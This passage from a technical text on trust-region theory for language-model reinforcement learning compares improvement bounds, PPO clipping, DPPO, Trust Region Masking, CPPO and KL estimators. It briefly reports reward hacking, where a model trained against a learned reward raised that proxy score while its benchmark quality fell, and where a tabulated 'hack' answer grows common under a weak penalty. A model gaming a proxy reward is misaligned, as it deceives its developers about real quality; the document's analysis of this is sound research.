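The second form of the surrogate shows why it differs from the true improvement. An exact calculation would multiply each output's reward by the relative change in its total probability, $\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T-1$, while the surrogate uses the sum of the per-token changes. For "aa" both ratios are 1.2, so the exact factor is 0.44 and the surrogate's is 0.40. The surrogate omits only the terms in which changes at different tokens multiply each other, so it matches the true improvement in value and gradient at $\pi=\mu$.

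Those terms can reverse the sign. Suppose $\mu$ begins 10% of its maths solutions with algebra and always gets those right, while its other solutions are right half the time. An update raises the share of algebra to 90% but lowers the success rate of those solutions to 20%. The surrogate includes a gain of 0.40 from the shift towards algebra and a loss of only 0.08 from the lower success rate, because only a tenth of the batch began with algebra. The estimated change is therefore +0.32, but accuracy actually falls from 55% to 23%, a change of −0.32.

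### The penalty for shifted contexts

Let $g_t(s)$ be the average advantage of the token that $\pi$ chooses in state $s$. The identity averages $g_t$ over the states that $\pi$ visits, while the surrogate averages it over the states that $\mu$ visits. The surrogate's error is the difference between these two averages, so it is small if $g_t$ is small everywhere or if the two policies visit mostly the same states.

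Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest token-level total variation between the two policies in any state. In every state the advantages average to zero under $\mu$, so only tokens whose probabilities have changed contribute to $g_t$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every advantage has absolute value at most 1, so $|g_t|\le 2\varepsilon$.

To compare the states, suppose we sample from the two policies together so that they choose the same token as often as their probabilities allow. While their states are the same, their next tokens differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Their states at token $t$ therefore differ with probability at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$, which also bounds the total variation distance between their state distributions at that token.

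The averages of a quantity no larger than $2\varepsilon$ over two such distributions differ by at most $2\times2\varepsilon\times(t-1)\varepsilon$. Adding up the positions gives

$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\mu)-L_\mu(\pi)\big|\;\le\;4\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\;=\;2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Qi and colleagues start from the ratio form of the surrogate and prove the same penalty for rewards of either sign with absolute value at most $\xi$:

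$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

The older version of this bound comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). It covers tasks with no fixed end, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. In Qi and colleagues' restatement, its penalty is $2\xi\gamma\varepsilon^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$, the coefficient of $\xi\varepsilon^2$ is 19,800, the same as $2T(T-1)$ for an output of 100 tokens. The two coefficients agree whenever $T=1/(1-\gamma)$. Language models are normally trained without a discount ($\gamma=1$), which makes the older penalty infinite, so text needs the finite-length form.

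In the two-token example $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.04, so the bound guarantees an improvement of at least $0.10-0.04=0.06$. The true improvement is 0.11. Subtracting ½ from every reward tightens the bound slightly, because it lowers $\xi$ from 1 to ½, which halves the penalty without changing the improvement or the surrogate. In the algebra example $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 and even the halved penalty is 1.28, so the bound correctly gives no assurance of improvement.

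### What a positive bound guarantees

The true improvement is at least as large as the right-hand side of the bound, so an update raises the expected reward whenever the right-hand side is positive. If the surrogate can rise at all, a small enough update can always achieve this, because for small steps the surrogate gain is proportional to the step size and the penalty to its square. Repeatedly maximising the right-hand side would therefore never lower the expected reward. This argument is the theoretical basis of trust-region algorithms, although their practical versions enforce a simpler constraint. The theorem also concerns exact averages, while a real batch gives only a noisy estimate of the surrogate, and the penalty does not account for that noise.

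The guarantee covers whatever reward appears in the formula, so with a proxy reward the theorem guarantees a gain in the proxy but not in the true reward. In the earlier example with three answers to a programming question, counting each answer as a single token gives $T=1$, which makes the penalty zero and the surrogate exact. When $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the bound guarantees the optimal policy's whole gain of 2.26 units in mean proxy reward, although the mean true reward drops almost to zero.

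Qi and colleagues encountered the same problem in practice. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model, using an algorithm that limits each update's divergence from the rollout policy. The learned reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, while the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of open-ended answers, fell. They attributed the fall to reward hacking and reported the results of the step-150 model. Limiting each update had made optimising the learned reward more reliable, which is the only benefit the theory guarantees.

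### A response of 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers into the bound for a reasoning task. The response has 4,096 tokens, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence at any token is at most 0.0001 nats. The divergence here runs from the rollout policy to the new policy, since the samples come from the rollout policy. Pinsker's inequality turns 0.0001 nats into a total variation of at most 0.00707, so the two policies hardly differ at any token. The classical error bound is nevertheless

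$$2\times4096\times4095\times0.00707^2\approx1{,}677.$$

The expected reward can only lie between 0 and 1, so the bound says nothing. Li and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, approximately $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the maximum token-level KL divergence. It holds as long as $\delta$ is no larger than $2/T$. With $\delta=0.0001$ throughout, the two formulas give these values:

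| Tokens in the output | Classical error bound | Bound with $T^{3/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 4.2 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35.0 |
| 16,384 | 26,842 | 280 |

The first row uses the continuation length from Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, and the last uses the maximum response length from several of Qi and colleagues' runs. At this divergence, the classical bound passes 1 just after 100 tokens and the tighter bound passes it at about 380. Li and colleagues note that the classical bound may be acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps, the kind of problem trust-region methods originally addressed.

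To bring the bound's error down to 0.1 at 4,096 tokens, the classical formula requires a token-level KL divergence between the two policies of at most $6\times10^{-9}$ nats, and the $T^{3/2}$ formula requires at most $3\times10^{-7}$. One of Li and colleagues' own successful training runs used a limit of 0.05 nats, more than eight million times what the classical formula allows.

Even an error of 0.1 would be too large at such small divergences. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward cannot change by more than the total variation over whole outputs. If no token diverges by more than $6\times10^{-9}$ nats, the chain rule caps the divergence over 4,096 tokens at $2.4\times10^{-5}$ nats, and Pinsker's inequality then caps the total variation, and therefore the true gain, at 0.0035. The bound would guarantee improvement only if the surrogate gain exceeded 0.1, which is at least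 28 times the largest possible true gain.

### Accumulation over positions

The figure of 1,677 is too large mostly because of how the classical proof adds up small differences. The proof assumes that each token adds another 0.00707 to the difference between the two policies' contexts. The sum exceeds 1, the largest possible difference, after 142 tokens and reaches 29 by the last token. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with progressively better ones.

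| Estimate of how far the contexts have shifted | Shift at the last token | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of token-level total variations | 29 | 1,677 |
| The same sum, capped at 1 | 1 | 113.8 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to the summed KL divergence | 0.45 | 35.0 |
| Whole-output KL divergence of 0.01 nats | 0.07 | 8.2 |
| Whole-output total variation of 0.05, and token-level total variation of 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.1 |

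The third row uses the exact additivity of KL divergence over tokens. After $t-1$ tokens, the KL divergence between the two context distributions is at most $(t-1)\delta$ nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds the shift between them by a multiple of the square root of this divergence, so the bound on the shift grows with $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$. Summing over $T$ tokens gives the power $T^{3/2}$.

The last two rows require more information. A maximum of 0.0001 nats at each of 4,096 tokens would allow up to 0.41 nats for the whole output, but the measured total here is only 0.01, which is realistic if most tokens diverge far less than the worst one. The formula for the fourth row is $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$, where $K$ is the whole-output divergence. Li and colleagues describe its growth as linear in $T$, which is true only if $K$ stays the same as outputs get longer. If the average divergence per token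 stays the same instead, $K$ is proportional to $T$ and the bound again grows with $T^{3/2}$.

Li and colleagues call their guarantee the first non-vacuous one for long outputs, and 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677, but it is still four times the range of the reward. Halving the penalty by shifting the rewards, as in the two-token example, lowers it to about 2, which is also too large. The assumptions behind the last three rows give a tighter limit when applied directly to the reward. A whole-output total variation of 0.05 means that the expected reward can rise or fall by at most 0.05, yet the bound allows an error of 4.1 in the estimate of that change.

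### Pinsker's inequality

Converting KL divergence to total variation adds less slack. Li and colleagues point out that Pinsker's inequality is close to exact when the difference between two distributions is spread evenly over the vocabulary, and loose when it is concentrated on a few tokens. In their example, the actual total variation is 0.005, while Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.00707. The classical penalty depends on the square of this distance, so using the actual value halves the penalty, from 1,677 to 839.

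Pinsker's inequality can be looser when a token's probability changes by a large factor. If an update lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.201 to 0.001, the reverse of the earlier example, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.666 on a total variation of 0.2, which makes the penalty 11 times too large. The original change, from 0.001 to 0.201, makes the penalty only 2.7 times too large because the divergence from the rollout policy is smaller.

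Measuring total variation directly avoids this slack at the token level. Over long outputs, however, bounding the shift through KL divergence is often better, since it gives 0.45 instead of an impossible 29. Li and colleagues therefore keep both kinds of bound and take the smallest.

### The worst context

The quantities $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are maxima over every context that could occur, including contexts that neither policy is likely to produce. Li and colleagues prove that limiting the divergence over whole outputs does not bound the maximum token-level divergence. In their construction, the two policies differ by 1 nat in a single context and agree everywhere else. If $\mu$ reaches that context once in a million outputs, the whole-output divergence is a millionth of a nat, but the token-level maximum is still 1 nat. For 4,096 tokens the classical bound is about 17 million, although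 the expected rewards of the two policies can differ by at most one millionth.

Something similar happens in real systems. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. A mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that computes updates can change which sub-networks handle a token. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. A single context with such a mismatch raises $\varepsilon$ to about 0.9 and the classical bound to 27 million, before any training.

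The maximum is also impossible to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token openings, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. A developer can measure the divergence in each context that appears in the batch. A large value proves that the condition fails, but even if every measured value is small, the condition could fail in a context outside the batch. Li and colleagues therefore treat their check on sampled responses as a test that can refute their theorem's condition. Their guarantee for the full surrogate still requires the token-level limit to hold in every context the model can reach.

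### The worst advantage

Even with the best possible estimate of the shift in contexts, one large factor remains. The figure of 4.1 is the product $4\times4096\times0.005\times0.05$, where 0.05 is the shift in contexts and the other numbers multiply to 82. The factor of 82 comes from allowing the largest possible advantage at every one of the 4,096 positions, always in the direction that increases the error.

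A single reward between 0 and 1 cannot produce so many large advantages. When tokens are sampled from $\mu$, $V$ is a running forecast of the final reward, and the advantages are the successive changes in that forecast. These changes are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the reward, which is at most ¼. The root-mean-square advantage over 4,096 tokens is therefore at most $\tfrac{1}{128}$, or about 0.008, whereas the bound uses 1.

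The bound can't use $\tfrac1{128}$ in place of 1, which would reduce 4.1 to 0.03, because a few tokens, such as a minus sign in the middle of a calculation, can decide the whole reward, and those may be the tokens that the update changes. The variance argument also applies to outputs from $\mu$, while the error arises in contexts that $\pi$ visits more often than $\mu$ does. A proof that used the small size of typical advantages would need an assumption about how the important tokens coincide with the changes in the policy, and none of the bounds here includes one.

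### Average divergence

Replacing the maximum divergence with an average seems an obvious remedy, since developers can estimate averages from the batch. Qi and colleagues derive such a bound. Let $D$ be the token-level total variation summed over an output and averaged over the outputs of $\mu$. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L_\mu(\pi)-4\xi D.$$

In the proof, the error is a sum over token positions. Each term multiplies the change in one token's probability by the change in the probability of everything after it. The average size of the first factor is twice the token-level total variation, and that of the second is twice the total variation between the two policies' continuations. The quadratic bound lets the second factor grow with the number of tokens left, but Qi and colleagues bound that total variation by 1, its maximum, which removes $T^2$ from the penalty. If every token in the 4,096-token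 example had a total variation of 0.00707, then $D$ would be 29 and the penalty would be 116 instead of 1,677.

Qi and colleagues recommend this form for long responses, and as a bound on the error it is much tighter. It can never certify an improvement, however. The surrogate is the average of the reward times $\sum_t(\rho_t-1)$. No reward is larger than $\xi$ in size, and the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ in any state is twice the total variation there, so

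$$L_\mu(\pi)\;\le\;\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t}|\rho_t-1|\Big]\;=\;2\xi D.$$

The surrogate gain is at most $2\xi D$ and the penalty is always $4\xi D$, so the right-hand side is at most $-2\xi D$. In the two-token example, $D$ is 0.2, the surrogate gain is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.8. The bound therefore allows performance to fall by as much as 0.70, whereas the quadratic form guaranteed a rise of at least 0.06.

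All that remains is a limit on how much an update can lose, and a simpler argument gives one at least as tight. Qi and colleagues show, in a lemma for another proof, that the total variation over whole outputs is at most $D$, so the expected reward can change by at most $2\xi D$ in either direction. This argument needs no surrogate and is never weaker than the average-divergence bound, whose right-hand side is at most $-2\xi D$.

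The same cap on the surrogate shows when the quadratic bound can succeed. Since $D$ is at most $T\varepsilon$, the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi T\varepsilon$, and it can exceed the penalty $2\xi T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$ only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{T-1}.$$

For 4,096 tokens, this means a total variation below 0.00024 in every context. Li and colleagues' example has a value of 0.00707, at which the classical bound could not guarantee that an update improves performance, even with the largest surrogate gain that this divergence permits.

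Li and colleagues also derive a compromise they call the adaptive bound. It multiplies the average divergence at each position by an estimate, instead of 1, of how far the rest of the output can shift. If the estimated shift is well below ½, the penalty can be smaller than the largest possible surrogate gain, so the bound could conceivably certify an improvement. But the estimate again depends on the maximum divergence over all contexts, which brings the same problems as before.

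### Weighting divergence by position

A change in the first token affects the context of every later token, while a change in the last token affects none. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, build this difference into the bound. Let $u_t$ be the average token-level total variation at position $t$, and let $\ell$ be the most that any single token may diverge. The error is then at most

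$$4\xi\,\ell\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\,u_t.$$

The weight $T-t$ is the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 4,096 tokens, divergence has a weight of 4,095 at the first token and 1 at the second-to-last. Mao and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit on divergence is too lenient at the beginning of a response and too strict at the end.

This conclusion is less secure than the formula suggests. The weights come from assuming that every later token may diverge by the full $\ell$. Before that simplification, the error bound is a sum over pairs of positions, in which the divergence at an earlier token multiplies the limit at a later one. An early change does no harm to the surrogate unless the policy also changes later on. If all one knows is the limit at each position, with $u_t$ at most $\ell_t$, the bound becomes

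$$4\xi\sum_{t<j}\ell_t\,\ell_j,$$

which has the same value whichever order the limits come in. A strict limit at the start and a loose one at the end give exactly the same bound as the reverse.

Experiments give some independent support for the ordering. Mao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with limits that loosened through each response, and compared it with a version trained with the same limits shuffled among the positions. The ordered version scored higher on competition mathematics. The pairwise bound alone does not predict this difference, because it does not distinguish the two versions.

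The new theorem gains its strength from a second condition, a budget on accumulated divergence. At every point in a response, the weighted average divergence of the tokens so far must not exceed $b$. The weights decrease along the response, though not so quickly that they fall faster than $T-t$. The penalty then becomes

$$2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\ell\,b,$$

so one of the two factors of $\ell$ in the uniform bound gives way to the smaller $b$. The condition has to hold at every point because an average over the complete response would let the policy diverge heavily at the start, where the weight $T-t$ is greatest, and compensate with small changes later. When it holds throughout, the worst arrangement is to spend the budget evenly. With equal weights, checking only the final average makes the penalty up to twice as large.

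For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Mao and colleagues limited total variation to 0.15 at the first token, relaxed the limit to 0.1875 by the last, and set the budget to 0.015. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, a uniform limit of 0.15 gives a penalty of about 2.9 million. With these settings, the new theorem reduces the penalty eightfold, to about 360,000.

Their appendix contains a tighter version, which caps the shift in later contexts at 1. With equal weights and a uniform limit of 0.15, its penalty grows only in proportion to $T$ and comes to about 480. But a budget of 0.015 per token over 8,000 tokens limits the surrogate gain to 240, half the penalty, so the bound cannot certify an improvement from any update at these settings. The same is true of Qi and colleagues' average-divergence bound, which uses the same cap.

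## What training code enforces in place of the divergence

The bounds on improvement assume a limit on how far the new policy's token distributions move from those of the rollout policy. PPO, the usual algorithm, compares only the probabilities that the two policies give to the one token the rollout policy sampled, so it does not measure that distance. Training code also uses samples to estimate the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and one popular estimator penalises a divergence other than the intended one.

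### PPO's clipped ratio

For each sampled token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the token's probability until that reaches 1.2 times its value under the rollout policy. From there the objective is flat, and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective goes flat once the probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. PPO never blocks an update that brings the ratio back towards 1.

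Qi and colleagues relate this rule to total variation through the identity

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\mu}|\rho_t-1|.$$

Half of $|\rho_t-1|$ for the sampled token thus estimates the total variation in that state from a single sample. The estimate is correct on average but can be far off for every token. In their example, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO blocks any further increase, although less than one percentage point of probability has moved. Another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the limit, so PPO allows a further decrease, although 19 percentage points have moved.

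If we treat all the other tokens in the second case as a single alternative, the total variation is 0.19. The rollout policy samples the common token 99% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.096, about half the true value. In the remaining 1% of cases the estimate is 9.5, although total variation cannot exceed 1. The upper limit has no effect on tokens whose probability starts above 0.83, because a 20% increase would take it above 1.

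To test whether the rule slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and removed the clip for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one sped up early learning but later led to a collapse in entropy. They also list the tokens that PPO-style clipping blocks most often, and highlight the numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". These lists are weaker evidence because they are raw counts, so common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are also listed, would appear even if clipping were unrelated to a token's function.

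A token's ratio can also leave the permitted range despite clipping. A single large step can carry it well outside, and clipping then removes the token's gradient but does not pull the ratio back. All tokens share the same network parameters, so updates to other tokens can push it further out.

### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

The mismatch between the program that samples text and the one that computes gradients also distorts the ratio. Li and colleagues trace it to several causes. Sampling engines such as vLLM store intermediate results at lower precision to save memory. The two programs also add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order. In mixture-of-experts models, these rounding differences are enough to cause the switches between sub-networks described earlier. Finally, systems that sample and train in parallel often generate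 text with parameters that are several updates old.

In the earlier example of such a switch, a token had probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. If the lower value is the sampling engine's, the ratio is 900 before any learning has taken place. If the response scored badly, PPO does not clip this token, because lowering its probability would bring the ratio back towards 1. Its gradient therefore enters the update with a weight of 900. (Li and colleagues describe this case with the two probabilities reversed, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.)

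Many open-source programs avoid such ratios by recomputing the old probabilities with the training engine and clipping relative to those. The ratio then starts at 1, but it no longer includes the mismatch. Qi and colleagues tested this choice on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100%. Methods with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate, and so did a method that clipped relative to the recomputed probabilities. An algorithm that measured divergence from the sampling engine's probabilities reached almost perfect scores, but it collapsed too when the researchers switched it to the recomputed probabilities. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training computation.

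They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse. Starting from the method with no trust region, they blocked an update only if it lowered the probability of a token in a badly scored response and that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates met the blocking condition. In this test, collapse came from a few very large changes at individual tokens rather than the slow accumulation of small changes that makes the theoretical bounds grow with length.

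### DPPO: a mask based on estimated divergence

Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the threshold on the ratio with one on the estimated divergence. It drops a token's gradient if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence in that state already exceeds the threshold. Comparing two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every token takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one together. The estimated total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

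| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO, ε = 0.2 | Estimated total variation | DPPO, limit 0.15 | DPPO, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | blocks | 0.0099 | allows | allows |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | allows | 0.19 | blocks | allows |

The last column matters because Qi and colleagues used a limit of 0.2 in most of their large runs with total variation. At that limit, DPPO would allow the change they use to illustrate PPO's leniency. The KL version would block it, because the change is 0.18 nats and the limit is 0.05 nats.

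Grouping tokens can lower the measured divergence but never raise it. If the sampled token keeps its probability while 40 percentage points move from one other token to another, the simple estimate is zero but the true total variation is 0.4. A finer estimate tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. In one run, those tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so this estimate misses very little. The two estimates nevertheless performed about equally well.

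The main comparison was with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which combines PPO's clipping with rewards measured relative to the group average. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters in five configurations and tested them on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores in all five. GRPO collapsed in one configuration, and CISPO, which caps the weight of each token's gradient but never drops the gradient, collapsed in another. The usual remedy for mixture-of-experts models is to record which sub-networks the sampling engine used and replay those choices in training. DPPO outperformed the other methods even when only they used this remedy.

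DPPO also helped with a learned reward. For the 4-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 59.4% before training to 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO. Qi and colleagues also used this benchmark to choose which checkpoint to report, which somewhat inflates the result.

### Trust Region Masking: rejecting whole responses

Li and colleagues object that dropping a token's gradient leaves the two policies as far apart as before. A large mismatch at one token also makes the rest of the response less reliable as a sample of what the new policy would write. Their method, Trust Region Masking, computes the KL divergence over the full vocabulary at every token of a response. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. A second version uses the average over the response's tokens.

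They acknowledge that the objection also applies to their own method, since rejecting a response does not bring the policies closer together either. Their guarantee still requires every context that the rollout policy can reach to stay within the threshold, and in that case the mask removes nothing. Even when few responses are rejected, they can account for much of the surrogate objective, because large ratios trigger rejection.

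Li and colleagues derive a separate guarantee that avoids this condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate and two other penalties from the estimated gain. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses. If 30% are rejected, the estimated gain would have to exceed 0.3, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, for the guarantee to show any improvement.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025. PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two engines' probabilities and lowered the score. Trust Region Masking kept training stable with either a limit of 0.05 nats at any token or a limit of 0.001 nats on the average. When the researchers doubled both limits, neither kept training stable alone, but the two together did. This suggests that isolated large mismatches and accumulated small ones can both harm training, although the evidence comes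 from one model and one benchmark.

Rejecting whole responses also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the method keeps 90% of 1,000-token responses, 66% of 4,096-token responses and 19% of 16,384-token responses. A model that needs long reasoning to solve hard problems would lose most of its successful examples. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response to reduce this bias.

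### CPPO: a budget on accumulated divergence

Mao and colleagues return to masking single tokens but take account of what came before. Their algorithm, CPPO (cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization), gives each position a weight $w_t$, which falls from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. Let $D_t$ be the estimated total variation at token $t$, $S_{t-1}$ the weighted sum of the earlier values and $W_{t-1}$ the sum of the earlier weights. CPPO permits an update that pushes the ratio further from 1 only if

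$$w_tD_t\ \le\ \min\big(\delta,\ \delta+\delta_bW_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\big).$$

The first term limits the individual token, as in DPPO. The second is the unused part of a budget that grows by about $\delta_b$ with every token. With $\delta=0.15$ and $\delta_b=0.015$, the budget after 100 tokens at full weight is 1.65. If the divergences so far add up to 1.0, the ordinary limit of 0.15 applies to the next token, but if they add up to 1.6, the limit drops to 0.05.

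A response can exceed this budget. The sum $S$ includes the divergence of every token, even those whose gradients CPPO has dropped, so it can keep growing after the budget is used up. For models without earlier fine-tuning, Mao and colleagues also vary the budget by setting $\delta_b$ to the 90th percentile of the response's token divergences, limited to between a minimum and twice that minimum. A response that has diverged more can therefore receive a larger budget.

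All three approaches were tested on four Qwen3 models. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, with 16 attempts at each question.

| Method | 1.7B, already fine-tuned | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
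| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO did best on every model, most clearly on the largest, which was the only one to write responses of up to 16,000 tokens. DPPO used the same divergence estimate and basic threshold as CPPO, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. On the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding either the position weights or the budget alone improved on DPPO. The version of Trust Region Masking that tests the maximum fell far behind on the largest model. This would be expected if it rejects most long responses, but Mao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

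Each score comes from the method's best checkpoint, chosen on the same exam questions, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The smallest gap, 0.9 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, amounts to less than one of the 90 questions. The gaps on the largest model, 5.6 points over DPPO and 16.6 over GRPO, are much harder to attribute to selection.

### The bounds at these thresholds

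The bound on the surrogate's error remains vacuous under all three methods at the thresholds their developers used. For rewards no larger than 1, DPPO's limit of 0.2 and responses of 16,384 tokens give a classical penalty of about 21 million. CPPO's published settings for the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model give about 360,000, as calculated earlier.

Li and colleagues' successful run allowed 0.05 nats at any token, so their figure of 4.1 does not apply to it. At that limit and 4,096 tokens, the best of their bounds that uses only the limit is about 2,600. Measuring total variation over whole outputs could tighten the bound, but the measured value would have to be below 0.0004 to bring the bound under 1, and a value that small would leave almost no room for improvement.

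The policies can also exceed the thresholds, because all three methods only remove gradients. The theory suggested which quantities to monitor, and the experiments support monitoring them, but a guarantee of improvement does not explain the methods' success in these runs.

### Two estimators of the KL penalty

The penalty towards the reference model raises a different problem. Its exact value is an average over every possible output, so training code estimates it from the sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two common estimators, known as K1 and K3. With $q_t=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$, they are

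$$\mathrm{K1}_t=-\log q_t,\qquad \mathrm{K3}_t=q_t-1-\log q_t.$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. K3 adds $q_t-1$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so both estimators have the same average. In the earlier example, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Estimator | If the policy samples "yes" | If it samples "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
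| K1 | 1.099 | −0.251 | 0.154 |
| K3 | 0.432 | 0.034 | 0.154 |

Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and two estimators with the same average can give different gradients.

### Reward or loss

Developers can put either estimator in one of two places. They can subtract its value from the reward, as PPO for human preferences traditionally does, and treat it as a fixed number. Or they can add its formula to the loss and let the software differentiate it, as GRPO does. For an estimate $k$ of the divergence over a whole output, the correct gradient has two parts:

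$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big].$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts. The first arises because changing the policy changes which outputs it samples, and the second because the estimate itself depends on the policy. Putting the estimator in the reward gives only the first part, and putting it in the loss gives only the second.

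For K1 the second part is zero, because it is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples. Using K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss adds noise and, on average, no penalty. For K3 neither part is correct alone, but using K3 in both the reward and the loss would give the correct gradient.

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
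| K1 | correct on average; stable | zero on average; unstable |
| K3 | biased; collapses | biased; stable |

The training results in this table come from Shah and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every run with K3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. With K1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every setting except 0.1. The Qwen model was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper is inconsistent about 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability, but their small test model, in which they could calculate the exact gradient, offers little support for this because the same combination had relatively low variance there.

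K3 in the loss is stable because it corresponds to a different but sensible penalty. In any given state, its average gradient is

$$-\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(v\mid s_t)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. It mainly discourages the policy from abandoning tokens that the reference model favours, and does less to stop it from adopting tokens that the reference model considered unlikely.

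The closed form for the optimal policy no longer applies to this penalty, and the new optimal policy can be very different. Suppose each of the three answers to the programming question in the earlier example is a single token. Maximising the reward minus $\beta$ times the reversed divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

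| β | Share of the hack, usual penalty | Share of the hack, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 86% |

If the code put K3 in the loss, the usual formula would badly mislead a developer who chose $\beta=2$ to prevent a rare hack from becoming common. Shah and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this because they used an automatic check of the final answer instead of a learned reward that the policy could exploit.

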